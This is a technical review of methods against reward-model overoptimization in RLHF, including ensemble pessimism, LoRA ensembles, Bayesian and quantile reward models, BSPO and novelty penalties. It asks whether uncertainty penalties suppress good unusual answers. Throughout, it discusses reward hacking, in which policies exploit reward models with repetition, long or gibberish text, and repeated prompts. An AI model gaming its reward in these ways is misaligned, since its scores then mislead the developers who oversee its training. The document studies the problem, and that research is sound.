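The gold score gives some information about good unusual answers. If the penalty had removed many responses that the gold model rates highly, the average gold score would probably have fallen, and it didn't. But the experiment also uses the gold model to define what is good. If the model underrates an unusual answer that people would enjoy, losing that answer doesn't lower the gold score and may even raise it. The proxies are trained on the gold model's labels, so they are likely to underrate the same answers.

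KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't show how diverse a policy's outputs are. Suppose a group of responses makes up one thousandth of the reference policy's outputs. A policy that gives only those responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, whether the group contains one response or a million. In best-of-n, KL divergence is even less informative, because Coste and colleagues calculate it from n alone and so get the same value for every rule.

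The paper's closest evidence about variety is the rise in disagreement under the mean rule, which shows that UWO steered the policy away from disputed responses. Many of those responses were probably exploits, since gold scores were also higher under UWO, but the figures do not show how many good answers the policy avoided as well.

The sample answers also show repetition within a single response. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single proxy names the right airport and then repeats, with small variations, that it is a major hub for many airlines. The answers from the ensemble-trained policies are shorter and less repetitive. If this pattern is general, pessimism would raise a measure such as distinct n-grams, which falls with repetition within responses as well as between them, without making the policy's answers to the same prompt differ more from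 each other. The improvement is uneven. Asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the policy trained with UWO compares it to a library and then repeats the phrase "access the data quickly and easily" four times.

For the same prompt, best-of-n with UWO chose an answer that compares cloud computing to a stack of pancakes, while best-of-n with the single proxy chose one that compares it to the sky. So the penalty does not always favour the most conventional response, though one answer per method is not enough to tell how often it does.

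### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take five times as much memory as one, a serious obstacle when each has billions of parameters and PPO needs the policy in memory too. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs. If the main network has M parameters and the final scoring layer has L, then k separate models need k(M + L) parameters. A linear-layer ensemble shares the main network and gives each member its own scoring layer, which takes M + kL. A LoRA ensemble also gives each member an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the shared network, and takes M + kL + kA, where A is the adapter's size.

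Zhang and colleagues used three-member ensembles and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. Ensembles consistently had higher win rates than a single reward model. Separate models and the LoRA ensemble did best in best-of-n, and the LoRA ensemble did best in PPO. Zhang and colleagues write that separate models needed too much memory for PPO, but their table of PPO results includes them.

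They found that the mean and a pessimistic score, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, performed similarly. That fits Coste and colleagues' best-of-n win rates, where most of the improvement came from averaging. The similarity may also reflect weaker optimization, since n went only up to 200, or about 4.3 nats, compared with 8.4 for Coste and colleagues.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested the shared network under heavier optimization and with a gold model. Their proxy had three scoring layers on one network and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Ordinary PPO overoptimized, while the shared network reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. It also needed one pass through the preference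 data instead of three.

They chose three members, saying that earlier work had found no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gap between three and four. Sharing a network also limits how far the members can disagree, which is why Zhang and colleagues introduced the adapters. When every scoring layer uses the same internal representation of a response, there is less disagreement to penalize.

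*UMM-RM* (2025) lists averaging the weights of several reward models as one alternative to a full ensemble. Only the averaged model has to be run, but it gives a single score, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

### Larger models and newer training methods

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design at a much larger scale, but used single proxies and did not train a policy. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, even with realistic label noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

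They also derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward, in a simplified setting where rewards follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit holds no matter how the developers fit the proxy, so an ensemble trained on the same comparisons can help the policy get closer to it but not exceed it. The formula also implies that allowing more divergence stops helping once K reaches about log(pM), so further optimization can reduce variety without a corresponding gain in quality.

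*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies WCO to DPO, which has no separate reward model and which Coste and colleagues did not test. The method trains several policies, calculates the reward implied by each policy's change relative to the reference policy, and takes the lowest. Because the implied rewards can have different zero points, it subtracts a per-prompt average from each before comparing them.

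*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that ensembles take too much computation for online training of large models. It instead uses one reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and pairs it with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Responses with uncertain rewards get less weight in that comparison. If the lower weight weakens both encouragement and discouragement, an unusual answer would stay near its original frequency, whereas UWO would make it less common.

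*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses an ensemble to find responses that reward models wrongly score highly, and adds them to the reward model's training data. This made RLHF more stable but took about three times the usual compute. The method can miss a bad response if every member of the ensemble scores it too highly, and Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembling did not remove such shared errors.

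In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that pessimistic methods also distort the scores of ordinary responses, which the reward model judges well. They call a response unsupported if it contains a word fragment that a model of the preference data would never produce at that point. Their proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

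Their method gives the lowest possible value to any unsupported fragment and leaves other values unchanged, and they report that it beat their baselines. This could help or hurt variety. Familiar responses keep their full scores even when an ensemble would have disagreed about them, but a good answer that uses an unfamiliar phrase gets the lowest possible value, however highly the reward model rates it.

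## Zhai and colleagues: does the penalty also suppress good unusual answers?

If the reward models in an ensemble disagree about everything unfamiliar, a penalty for disagreement should discourage good, original answers as well as answers that exploit the reward models. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, raised this worry about their own method, UP-RLHF, because of one experimental result. They did not test it, and it remains mostly a suspicion.

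### How UP-RLHF works

The method addresses a weakness in the KL penalty. For a single sampled response, the penalty is β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is positive only if the policy now gives that response more often than the reference policy does. If the policy gives it half as often, the logarithm is −0.69 and the penalty becomes a small bonus. So if the reward model overrates a bad response, the KL penalty does not discourage it until it has become more common than it was in the reference policy. Zhai and colleagues wanted a second penalty that grows as responses become less like the reward model's training data, and they used ensemble disagreement to estimate it.

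The five members of their ensemble share one pretrained network, and each has its own LoRA adapter. An adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + B·A, where A and B are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so at first no adapter has any effect. Zhai and colleagues found that members trained this way stayed too similar for their disagreement to indicate uncertainty well.

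To make the adapters differ, Zhai and colleagues stack the A matrices of all five members into one tall matrix. If the members are identical, the stack has as many independent rows as one member, and if they are completely different, it has five times as many. Maximizing that count directly is computationally intractable, so the training objective uses a smooth substitute, the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size in each independent direction). The nuclear norm is divided by the Frobenius norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size, so that the adapters can't increase the result just by growing.

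Suppose there are two members with one row each. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are 1.41 and 0, the overall size is 1.41, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 1, and the ratio rises to 1.41.

This term acts on the weights, not the scores, so adapters with very different weights can still make the same mistake. The preference objective also constrains only the average of the five scores, so two adapters could err in opposite directions on a familiar response, and the method would count that response as uncertain.

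During PPO, the reward for a response becomes:

r̃ = r̄ − β₂·(u − ū)

Here r̄ is the mean of the five scores, u is their standard deviation, and ū is the average uncertainty of all responses so far. Subtracting ū gives responses with below-average uncertainty a small bonus, but does not change how two responses to the same prompt compare. UWO subtracts the variance instead of the standard deviation. UP-RLHF also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and squares the log ratio, so the policy is penalized for making a sampled response rarer as well as for making it more common.

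### What the experiments found

Zhai and colleagues ran experiments on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions as a helpful assistant. For summarization, the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, the reward models had about 350 million, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the preference data. For the assistant task, the policy and the reward models had 7 billion parameters each, the preferences came from people, and the gold model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on a larger set of preferences. They used four random seeds for summarization but don't report how many they used for the assistant task.

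Pushing the adapters apart made little difference to accuracy. On summaries, a single fully fine-tuned reward model agreed with 69.4% of the test labels, and the LoRA ensemble agreed with 69.7% with or without the extra term. On the assistant task, agreement was 68.5% for the single model, 71.0% for the ensemble without the extra term and 72.0% for the ensemble with it.

The difference appeared once a policy trained against the ensembles. The plain ensemble's uncertainty rose sharply while the policy was still within 50 nats of the reference policy. After that, it was of little use for separating responses with high gold scores from those of an overoptimized policy. With the extra term, uncertainty rose gradually as the policy moved away.

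The worry comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. Without the uncertainty penalty, PPO on the ensemble's mean score overoptimized significantly, even with the improved adapters. With the penalty, the uncertainty of the policy's outputs stayed moderate, the overoptimization disappeared, and the gold score improved, but the reward model's score fell.

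UP-RLHF also beat ordinary RLHF by a large margin in gold score on both tasks, and on summaries it did so with less KL divergence. But ordinary RLHF used a single reward model and the usual KL penalty, so the two methods differ in several ways, and the ablation is better evidence about the uncertainty penalty itself.

### The suspicion, step by step

Zhai and colleagues suggest that the reward-model score may have fallen because the penalty limits the policy's exploration of responses unlike the training data, "whether these outputs are high-quality or low-quality". They connect this to the exploration–exploitation dilemma in reinforcement learning, where a learner must choose between trying something new and repeating what already works. They also list as a limitation that the penalty may be too conservative, particularly for good outputs close to the training data.

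For the penalty to suppress good unusual answers, three things have to be true:

1. Good unusual answers get higher uncertainty than equally good ordinary ones.
2. The penalty is larger than their advantage in reward. Suppose an ordinary answer has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while an unusual one has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The unusual answer leads by 0.5 and has 0.6 more uncertainty, so any β₂ above 0.83 puts it behind.
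3. The trained policy therefore gives the unusual answer less often.

Zhai and colleagues provide partial evidence for the first step. The plain ensemble's uncertainty jumped early, while the gold model still rated the responses highly, but the curves average over all outputs and don't show unusual ones separately. Zhai and colleagues did not measure the second step. For the third, they show that the policy produced fewer uncertain responses under the penalty, but not how many of the missing responses were good.

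The lower reward-model score does not settle the question either. A policy that maximizes r̄ − β₂·u will usually end up with a lower r̄ than one that maximizes r̄ alone, whatever kind of response it gives up. Adding an exploit to the two answers above shows how little the averages reveal. Suppose the exploit has a mean score of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and that the gold model scores the ordinary answer at 1, the unusual one at 2 and the exploit at −2. The reference policy gives the unusual answer 10% of the time. With β = 1 under the standard KL penalty, and β₂ = 1, the best policies are:

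| Exploit's share in the reference policy | Reward | Ordinary | Unusual and good | Exploit | Average reward-model score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Mean | 35% | 6.5% | 58% | 4.0 | −0.7 |
| 1% | Penalized | 79% | 8.0% | 13% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | Mean | 74% | 13.6% | 12% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | Penalized | 90% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

In both versions, the gold score rises and the reward-model score falls, as in the ablation. The penalty makes the good unusual answer more common in the first version, because the exploit had crowded out everything else, but rarer in the second. The first two steps hold in both versions, so together they do not guarantee the third. As in the earlier example with three responses, the result depends on what the policy would have produced without the penalty.

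The size of β₂ also matters. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), which estimates uncertainty with a single reward model, reports that a penalty weight of 50 kept the policy from exploring or learning a stable strategy, while a weight of 10 gave the best results. These weights are on that method's own scale, so they do not carry over to UP-RLHF.

### The reply: uncertain high scores are often exploits

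Defenders of pessimism can answer that it removes mostly bad responses, and that bad responses of this kind tend to be repetitive. The best evidence for the first claim comes from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, which checked whether disagreement between two reward models tracks quality. The two 8-billion-parameter models differed only in their random seeds, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model scored the responses for quality.

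The correlation between uncertainty and gold score depended on where the responses came from. It was −0.05, practically zero, among ordinary samples from the starting policy, and −0.70 among responses from a second policy trained specifically to find high scores with high disagreement. Zhai and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is informative when it is large but of little use for ranking responses when it is small, so a penalty on every response may just add noise to training.

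This evidence supports both sides. For ordinary responses, a penalty that ignores quality will lower the scores of good answers about as much as those of bad ones. For extreme cases, it mostly lowers the scores of bad answers. However, the paper uses the same symbol for the spread between the two models' scores and for the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's. Under the second definition, a low score from the second model is enough to make a response "uncertain", which alone would produce a negative correlation with quality.

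Human judges gave firmer support. When they compared the responses found by this search with ordinary ones, they judged the high-scoring, high-disagreement response worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for three leading reward models. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, one to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and one to text without punctuation. But the search aimed for responses that the second model scored very low, so these percentages don't measure how often uncertain responses are bad when nobody has searched for bad ones.

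These exploits may be repetitive. Zhai and colleagues found that adding about 1,000 of them to the reward model's training data worked best and that adding more made the final policy worse, which they suggest is because the exploits are not very diverse. If so, a policy that learned one of them would give much the same kind of answer to every prompt, and removing that exploit would protect diversity across prompts. Their explanation for this side result is still a guess, because they did not measure the diversity of the exploits or of the policy's outputs.

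Because ordinary and extreme uncertainty differ sharply, one compromise would be to penalize only responses whose uncertainty is far above normal. The paper uses such a cutoff, 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's average, to select exploits for training. A penalty with the same cutoff would spare moderately unusual answers, but it would still penalize a good answer whose uncertainty is as high as an exploit's.

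### Moving the penalty into preference training

DPO generates no new responses during training, so a penalty there can only change how much the policy learns from answers already in the data. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) added one in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* for a different reason. They argue that DPO overfits to mislabelled and ambiguous comparisons because it makes its strongest updates on pairs where the policy disagrees with the label, and when the label is wrong, the policy may be right.

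In DPO, each response has an implicit reward r̂ = β·log(π/π_ref), which is positive if the policy has made the response more likely. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l), where σ turns a difference in reward into a Bradley–Terry probability. The simpler version of the penalty adds the difference in uncertainty:

loss = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l + u_w − u_l)

The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−(r̂_w − r̂_l) − (u_w − u_l)). Both implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so this factor is 0.50 without a penalty. It falls to 0.27 if the preferred answer has one more unit of uncertainty than the rejected one, and rises to 0.73 if the rejected answer has one more unit.

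Suppose annotators chose an odd, inventive story over a familiar one, and the reward models give odd stories high uncertainty. The policy then learns about half as much from that judgement as it otherwise would. If the annotators chose the familiar story, the policy learns about 50% more. The suspicion that the penalty suppresses good unusual answers therefore follows almost directly from the formula, and the only open question is whether inventive answers get higher uncertainty.

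The second version multiplies each implicit reward by exp(u/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Houliston and colleagues describe this as pessimistic too, because an uncertain preferred answer needs a smaller implicit reward to reach the same loss. But the multiplier also scales the update. When both implicit rewards are zero, a multiplier of 2 doubles the strength of the first update to the preferred answer's probability. The method therefore speeds up learning from uncertain preferred answers at first and slows it later.

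Houliston and colleagues tested these methods with GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model that was small even for 2024, and estimated uncertainty using five reward models that matched 67% of the test labels. On 500 test prompts, the average reward was −0.001 for ordinary DPO, 0.021 for the best additive version and 0.099 for the best multiplicative version, each with a standard error of 0.011. The additive version, which is plainly pessimistic, did about as well as no penalty. The multiplicative version, which begins by favouring uncertain preferred answers, produced the clear gain.

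The scores also came from the same kind of reward models that supplied the penalties. Houliston and colleagues concede that their ensemble may have overfitted to the style of its training data and be inaccurate for "different but still preferable text". An evaluation with that flaw would not detect the loss of good unusual answers and could even count it as an improvement.

Their test of sampling temperature is more relevant to variety. Raising the temperature makes a model's output more random, so rarer words appear more often. The average reward of every model fell at high and low temperatures, but it fell less for the penalized models than for ordinary DPO. A user could therefore raise the temperature with a smaller loss of measured reward. The experiment did not measure how much the resulting answers differed from one another.

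### Penalizing unfamiliar words directly

Behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), the method of Dai and colleagues, uses the predicted probability of each word fragment instead of disagreement. Their reward model keeps the part of the language model that predicts the next fragment, and they train that part on the preference data alongside the score. A fragment counts as unsupported if this predictor gives it a probability below 1 in 10,000. BSPO penalizes unsupported fragments through PPO's value estimate, a forecast of the reward that the finished response will get.

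Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with ensemble methods using a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They trained ensembles of four reward models for UWO and WCO. BSPO's gold score kept rising at every reward model size, while most of the other methods overoptimized. UWO and PPO without a penalty both moved towards the longest responses the model could produce. For UWO, this suggests that all four reward models scored longer answers higher, which would have left little disagreement to penalize. WCO's responses were shorter, and BSPO's were between WCO's and UWO's in length.

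In a second comparison, the reward model was trained on preference data that no gold model had relabelled, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the outputs in place of people. After 158 training steps, BSPO's responses beat those of the starting policy 62% of the time, compared with 52% for WCO and 47% for ordinary PPO. Compared directly, BSPO beat WCO 57% of the time.

So the worst-case ensemble (WCO) avoided damage but gained very little. BSPO gained more while staying closer to familiar text than the ensembles did. The gains that WCO missed in these experiments would therefore probably have come more from ordinary answers that it scored too low than from unusual ones. This fits the limitation Zhai and colleagues describe, which is about good outputs near the training data.

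BSPO also has a drawback for unusual answers, because it discards the reward model's judgements of unsupported responses, which were poor but still better than guessing. When Dai and colleagues raised the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the policy improved more slowly. They suggest that the stricter test wrongly classed some fragments as unsupported. Neither paper measures the effect of such errors more directly.

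BSPO discourages unusual wording, which overlaps only partly with unusual ideas. A conventional answer that contains one rare surname can fall below the threshold, while an original argument in plain words may pass. Going by this mechanism, BSPO should reduce diversity more on n-gram measures than on embedding measures, but the paper reports neither.

The theory behind BSPO guarantees steady improvement until the policy is the best one that uses only supported fragments. In the proof, each new policy always picks the fragment with the highest value, so it gives one answer per prompt. Dai and colleagues also include a KL penalty in their algorithm, and any variety left at the optimum would have to come from that penalty.

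### Creative answers remain untested

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a policy with and without an uncertainty penalty and checked the effect on creative or atypical answers. The closest work explicitly rewards unusual answers and controls quality by other means.

*Creative Priming* (2026) calculates the reward for a response by multiplying its quality score by how much it differs from other responses to the same prompt, and optionally by how far it departs from the reference model. A response with a quality score of zero therefore gets no reward, however different it is. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains on groups of six responses to a prompt and gives credit for diversity only if a response's quality score is above a threshold for that prompt. Without a threshold, according to the paper, a policy can get diversity credit for irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long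 text.

Neither reward subtracts anything for uncertainty. Both rely on the reward model's scores for unusual answers, which are the scores a pessimist has most reason to doubt. A strange answer that the reward model overrates passes the gate and also receives a diversity bonus, while a good unusual answer that it underrates gets little or no credit for being different.

Researchers could test directly, with existing methods, whether the penalty suppresses good unusual answers. They would need a set of answers that people have rated for both quality and originality, so they could compare the ensemble's uncertainty on good original answers with its uncertainty on good conventional ones. They would then train two policies, one with the penalty and one without, and have each answer the same prompts many times. Readers would count how many good original answers each policy gave.

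## Bayesian reward models and penalties on atypical responses

A single reward model can estimate uncertainty along with its score, without an ensemble. Depending on the method, the estimate may reflect gaps in the preference data, disagreement between raters, overlap between scores, or distance from the text the policy usually produces. A rare but good answer can be uncertain by one of these measures but not by another, so whether penalties suppress good unusual answers, as Zhai and colleagues suspect, depends partly on the method.

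### A posterior over the scoring layer

Most reward models end in a weighted sum. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called features, and the scoring layer multiplies them by weights θ, so that r = θᵀz. An ordinary reward model keeps only the best-fitting θ. A Bayesian last layer keeps a Gaussian distribution over θ, which gives every response a Gaussian distribution over its reward. *RewardUQ* sets out the calculation:

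1. Before training, each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance 1/c.
2. Training finds the most probable θ by minimizing the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus (c/2)·‖θ‖².
3. The Laplace approximation replaces the exact posterior with a Gaussian around that θ. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where moving θ quickly worsens the fit.
4. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the reward under this Gaussian:

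u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = c·I + Σ w·(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and w is largest when the model scores the two about equally. *RewardUQ* sets every w to 1 to avoid repeated computation. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every comparison then leaves H unchanged, so u depends on which responses people compared, not on which they preferred.

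Suppose there are two features, clear structure and wordplay, and c = 1. In 99 training comparisons, the two responses differ by 1 in structure and not at all in wordplay. The diagonal entries of H are then 100 for structure and 1 for wordplay. An answer with one unit of structure and no wordplay has u = 0.1, and adding one unit of wordplay raises u to about 1.0. Step 2 leaves the weight for wordplay at zero because the comparisons provide no evidence about it. Adding wordplay therefore increases the uncertainty without changing the predicted reward, so a pessimistic penalty lowers the answer's reward whether the wordplay is good or bad.

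But u doesn't measure how unusual a response is. If every training response, preferred or rejected, has the same polite opening, the comparisons can't show how the opening affects reward. An ordinary polite answer might then have a u of about 1.0, while a rare answer without the opening has 0.1, so a penalty on u would favour the rare one. Calculating the uncertainty of the difference in reward between two responses avoids this problem for pairs that share the opening, because the shared feature cancels.

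The method takes little compute. Hahami and colleagues report that it needs one pass through the network plus a matrix multiplication whose operation count grows with the square of the number of features. *RewardUQ* compared it with other methods, training on three preference sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and using networks of up to 32 billion parameters. The paper's ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident errors, counting a prediction as confident if the two responses' reward ranges don't overlap. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings, but an ensemble of small scoring networks beat it on the smallest preference set.

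### Extending the posterior to the adapters

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) put the posterior on LoRA adapter weights throughout the network. The variance of a response's reward is then Λ = gᵀΣg, where Σ is the posterior covariance of the adapter weights and g is the gradient of the score with respect to those weights. If only the scoring layer's weights have a posterior, g is z, which gives the earlier formula.

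The experiments used the gold-model design of Coste and colleagues, with a 70-million-parameter proxy. With an ordinary proxy, the gold score in best-of-n began to fall at large n. Subtracting either k·√Λ or k·Λ from the reward reduced this decline, and the two penalties worked about equally well. According to the paper's conclusion, the method also gave the highest gold reward in RLHF without a KL penalty, but the results section covers only best-of-n.

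An ensemble did significantly better than the single proxy, and adding the Bayesian penalty to the ensemble helped further. However, the combined formula doesn't account for disagreement among the members. It assumes they are independent and takes the variance of their average score to be the sum of the Λ values divided by the square of the number of members. If each of five members has Λ = 1, the variance is 0.2 whether they score a response 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 or 0, 0, 0, 0, 10. The mean is also 2 in both cases, so the rule gives both responses the same value, although UWO would penalize the second heavily. Members trained on the same data are also unlikely to be independent, so 0.2 is probably too small.

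*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) updates the posterior from a few examples at the time of use. In principle, someone who likes an unusual style could supply examples of it to reduce the penalty on similar answers.

### Quantiles: how much ratings vary

The posterior measures epistemic uncertainty. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) instead models differences in taste between annotators. The training data give each response absolute ratings for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. For each attribute, the method estimates 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

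An estimate q of quantile τ has this loss for a rating l:

loss = τ·(l − q) if l ≥ q, and (1 − τ)·(q − l) otherwise

At τ = 0.05, the loss for an estimate that is too high is 19 times the loss for one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles at a level that about 5% of ratings fall below. A second network sets a weight for each attribute based on the prompt, and the reward's quantile at τ is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at τ.

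That last step can exaggerate the spread, because it treats all attributes as high together or low together. Suppose helpfulness and safety are each equally likely to be rated 0 or 1, and are weighted equally. The method gives a combined reward of 0 or 1, each half the time. But if the raters who find the response helpful are exactly those who find it unsafe, the combined reward is always 0.5.

To make the policy cautious, Dorka trains it on the average of −exp(−a·r) over the estimated reward distribution, where a controls the caution. This average includes every quantile but gives more weight to the low ones, which Hahami and colleagues loosely describe as optimizing the lower quantiles. With a = 1/β, the average equals −exp(−r̃/β), where r̃ is the pessimistic effective reward that Hahami and colleagues derived. Because this increases with r̃, best-of-n would choose the same response under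 either reward.

Reinforcement learning would give a different policy, because the exponential shrinks differences between good answers. With a = 2 and no uncertainty, raising a reward from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.33 to the training signal, but raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 adds only 0.07. Under the same KL penalty, the policy would favour the better of two good answers much less strongly than the better of two bad ones. That should help preserve variety among good answers, though Dorka did not test this.

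On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response, Dorka's quantile method scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model with one value per attribute, scored 90.8, and the Bradley–Terry model that supplied the frozen features scored 83.6. The 0.4-point lead over ArmoRM is the fairer measure of what the quantiles added. Dorka then trained two 8-billion-parameter policies, one on the average reward and one on the cautious version. Their average rewards were similar, but the cautious policy had higher rewards from the 5th to the 25th percentile. These rewards came from the same reward model used in training, so they would not reveal errors in that model.

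### PURM: a mean and a spread per response

The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM) is trained on ordinary preference pairs to output a mean μ and a spread s for each response. It predicts preferences by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over a Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². If the means differ by 2 and the spreads are zero, the model predicts an 88% chance that the response with the higher mean is preferred. With a combined spread √(s₁² + s₂²) of 2, this falls to about 78%. Training therefore shrinks the spread on comparisons the model gets right and widens it on those it gets wrong.

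PURM does not use s itself as the uncertainty. It measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²))·exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The uncertainty u is the average BC over a large set of other responses, and the reward for reinforcement learning is μ − λ·u. The paper argues that a spread matters only relative to the distance between means.

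The penalty can be smaller for responses with higher or less certain rewards, which is odd for a pessimistic method. Suppose the rewards of all other responses have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A new response with the same mean and spread has u = 1, while one with a mean of 4 and a spread of 1 has u = 0.14. With λ = 10, the weight the paper used, the penalties are 10 and 1.4, so the gap between the two rewards grows from 4 to about 12.6. A response that the model overrates would get the same reduction in penalty as one that is truly outstanding. If the new response instead has a mean of 0 and a spread of 3, u is 0.77, so it gets a smaller penalty than a response with the same mean and a more certain reward.

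Tests of the uncertainty estimate were nevertheless encouraging. PURM's uncertainty rose as more training labels were reversed, until half were reversed, and then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. The uncertainty of a five-member ensemble did not follow this pattern. PURM was also more uncertain about mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than about ordinary chat. But the paper averages the overlap between responses within each dataset. This result therefore shows that PURM scored unfamiliar responses similarly, but it does not show that PURM could pick out one strange response among familiar ones.

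The policy trained by reinforcement learning had 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with those of GPT-4o. With PURM, the policy won 54.7% of comparisons at its best, against 49.1% with an ordinary reward model, 50.3% with WCO and 47.8% with UWO. It peaked at step 960 with PURM and at step 640 with the ordinary reward model. Using s as the penalty instead of the overlap gave worse results.

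### Caution: a penalty on what the policy rarely writes

In reinforcement learning, curiosity methods give a learner a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They train a small network to predict the output of a fixed one, and the prediction error stays large wherever the small network has had little practice. Sun and colleagues give a language model a novelty bonus of this kind. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reverse the sign and subtract the error from the reward in best-of-n:

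score(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − λ·‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖²

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, T is the activations at one of the reward model's internal layers, and P is the small predictor. The predictor trains without labels on the policy's own responses to typical prompts, then stays fixed. Its error is small on responses typical of the policy and large on atypical ones.

Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely than lightweight ones, with an error of 0.127 against 0.24 to 0.28, but gave lower accuracy because they also predicted the features of atypical responses well. Accuracy was also lower when Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialized network as the target, as in one well-known curiosity method. With 512 samples, it never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's own features.

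#### Three test sets, one training set

Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy and counted an answer as good only if it was correct. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They then tested it on held-out GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, whose tasks come from outside mathematics. They varied the number of samples N from 1 to 512.

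| Test set | Selection by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Penalty only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Penalty only | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

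The paper reports relative gains on GSM8K of 4.2% over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy, both calculated from the combined method's peak of 82.6%. When both methods are measured at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. The paper also describes the combined method's accuracy as rising steadily with N, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

The penalty carried over to new prompts better than the reward did, and leaving out the reward model worked best on the two unfamiliar test sets. Yu and colleagues explain that reward models follow superficial signs of quality on problems much harder than those in their training data. With 512 samples to choose from on BigBench-Hard, the reward model alone almost always picked a wrong answer.

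Part of the gain may come from favoring responses in the expected format. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked solution out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first. However, the penalty could also lower the rank of a correct solution in an unfamiliar format.

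The results for penalty-only selection also depend on the kind of task. Choosing the most typical of many attempts resembles taking a majority vote, which works when correct attempts reach the same answer and incorrect attempts reach different ones. A request for a short story has no single right answer on which typical responses could converge.

#### Why the theory does not cover good unusual answers

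Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, best-of-n with the penalty beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows at least in proportion to √log N. In this setting, responses are points in a high-dimensional space, and the true reward depends on only a few dimensions. The learned reward is correct along those dimensions but can be wrong along the others, where the penalty discourages movement.

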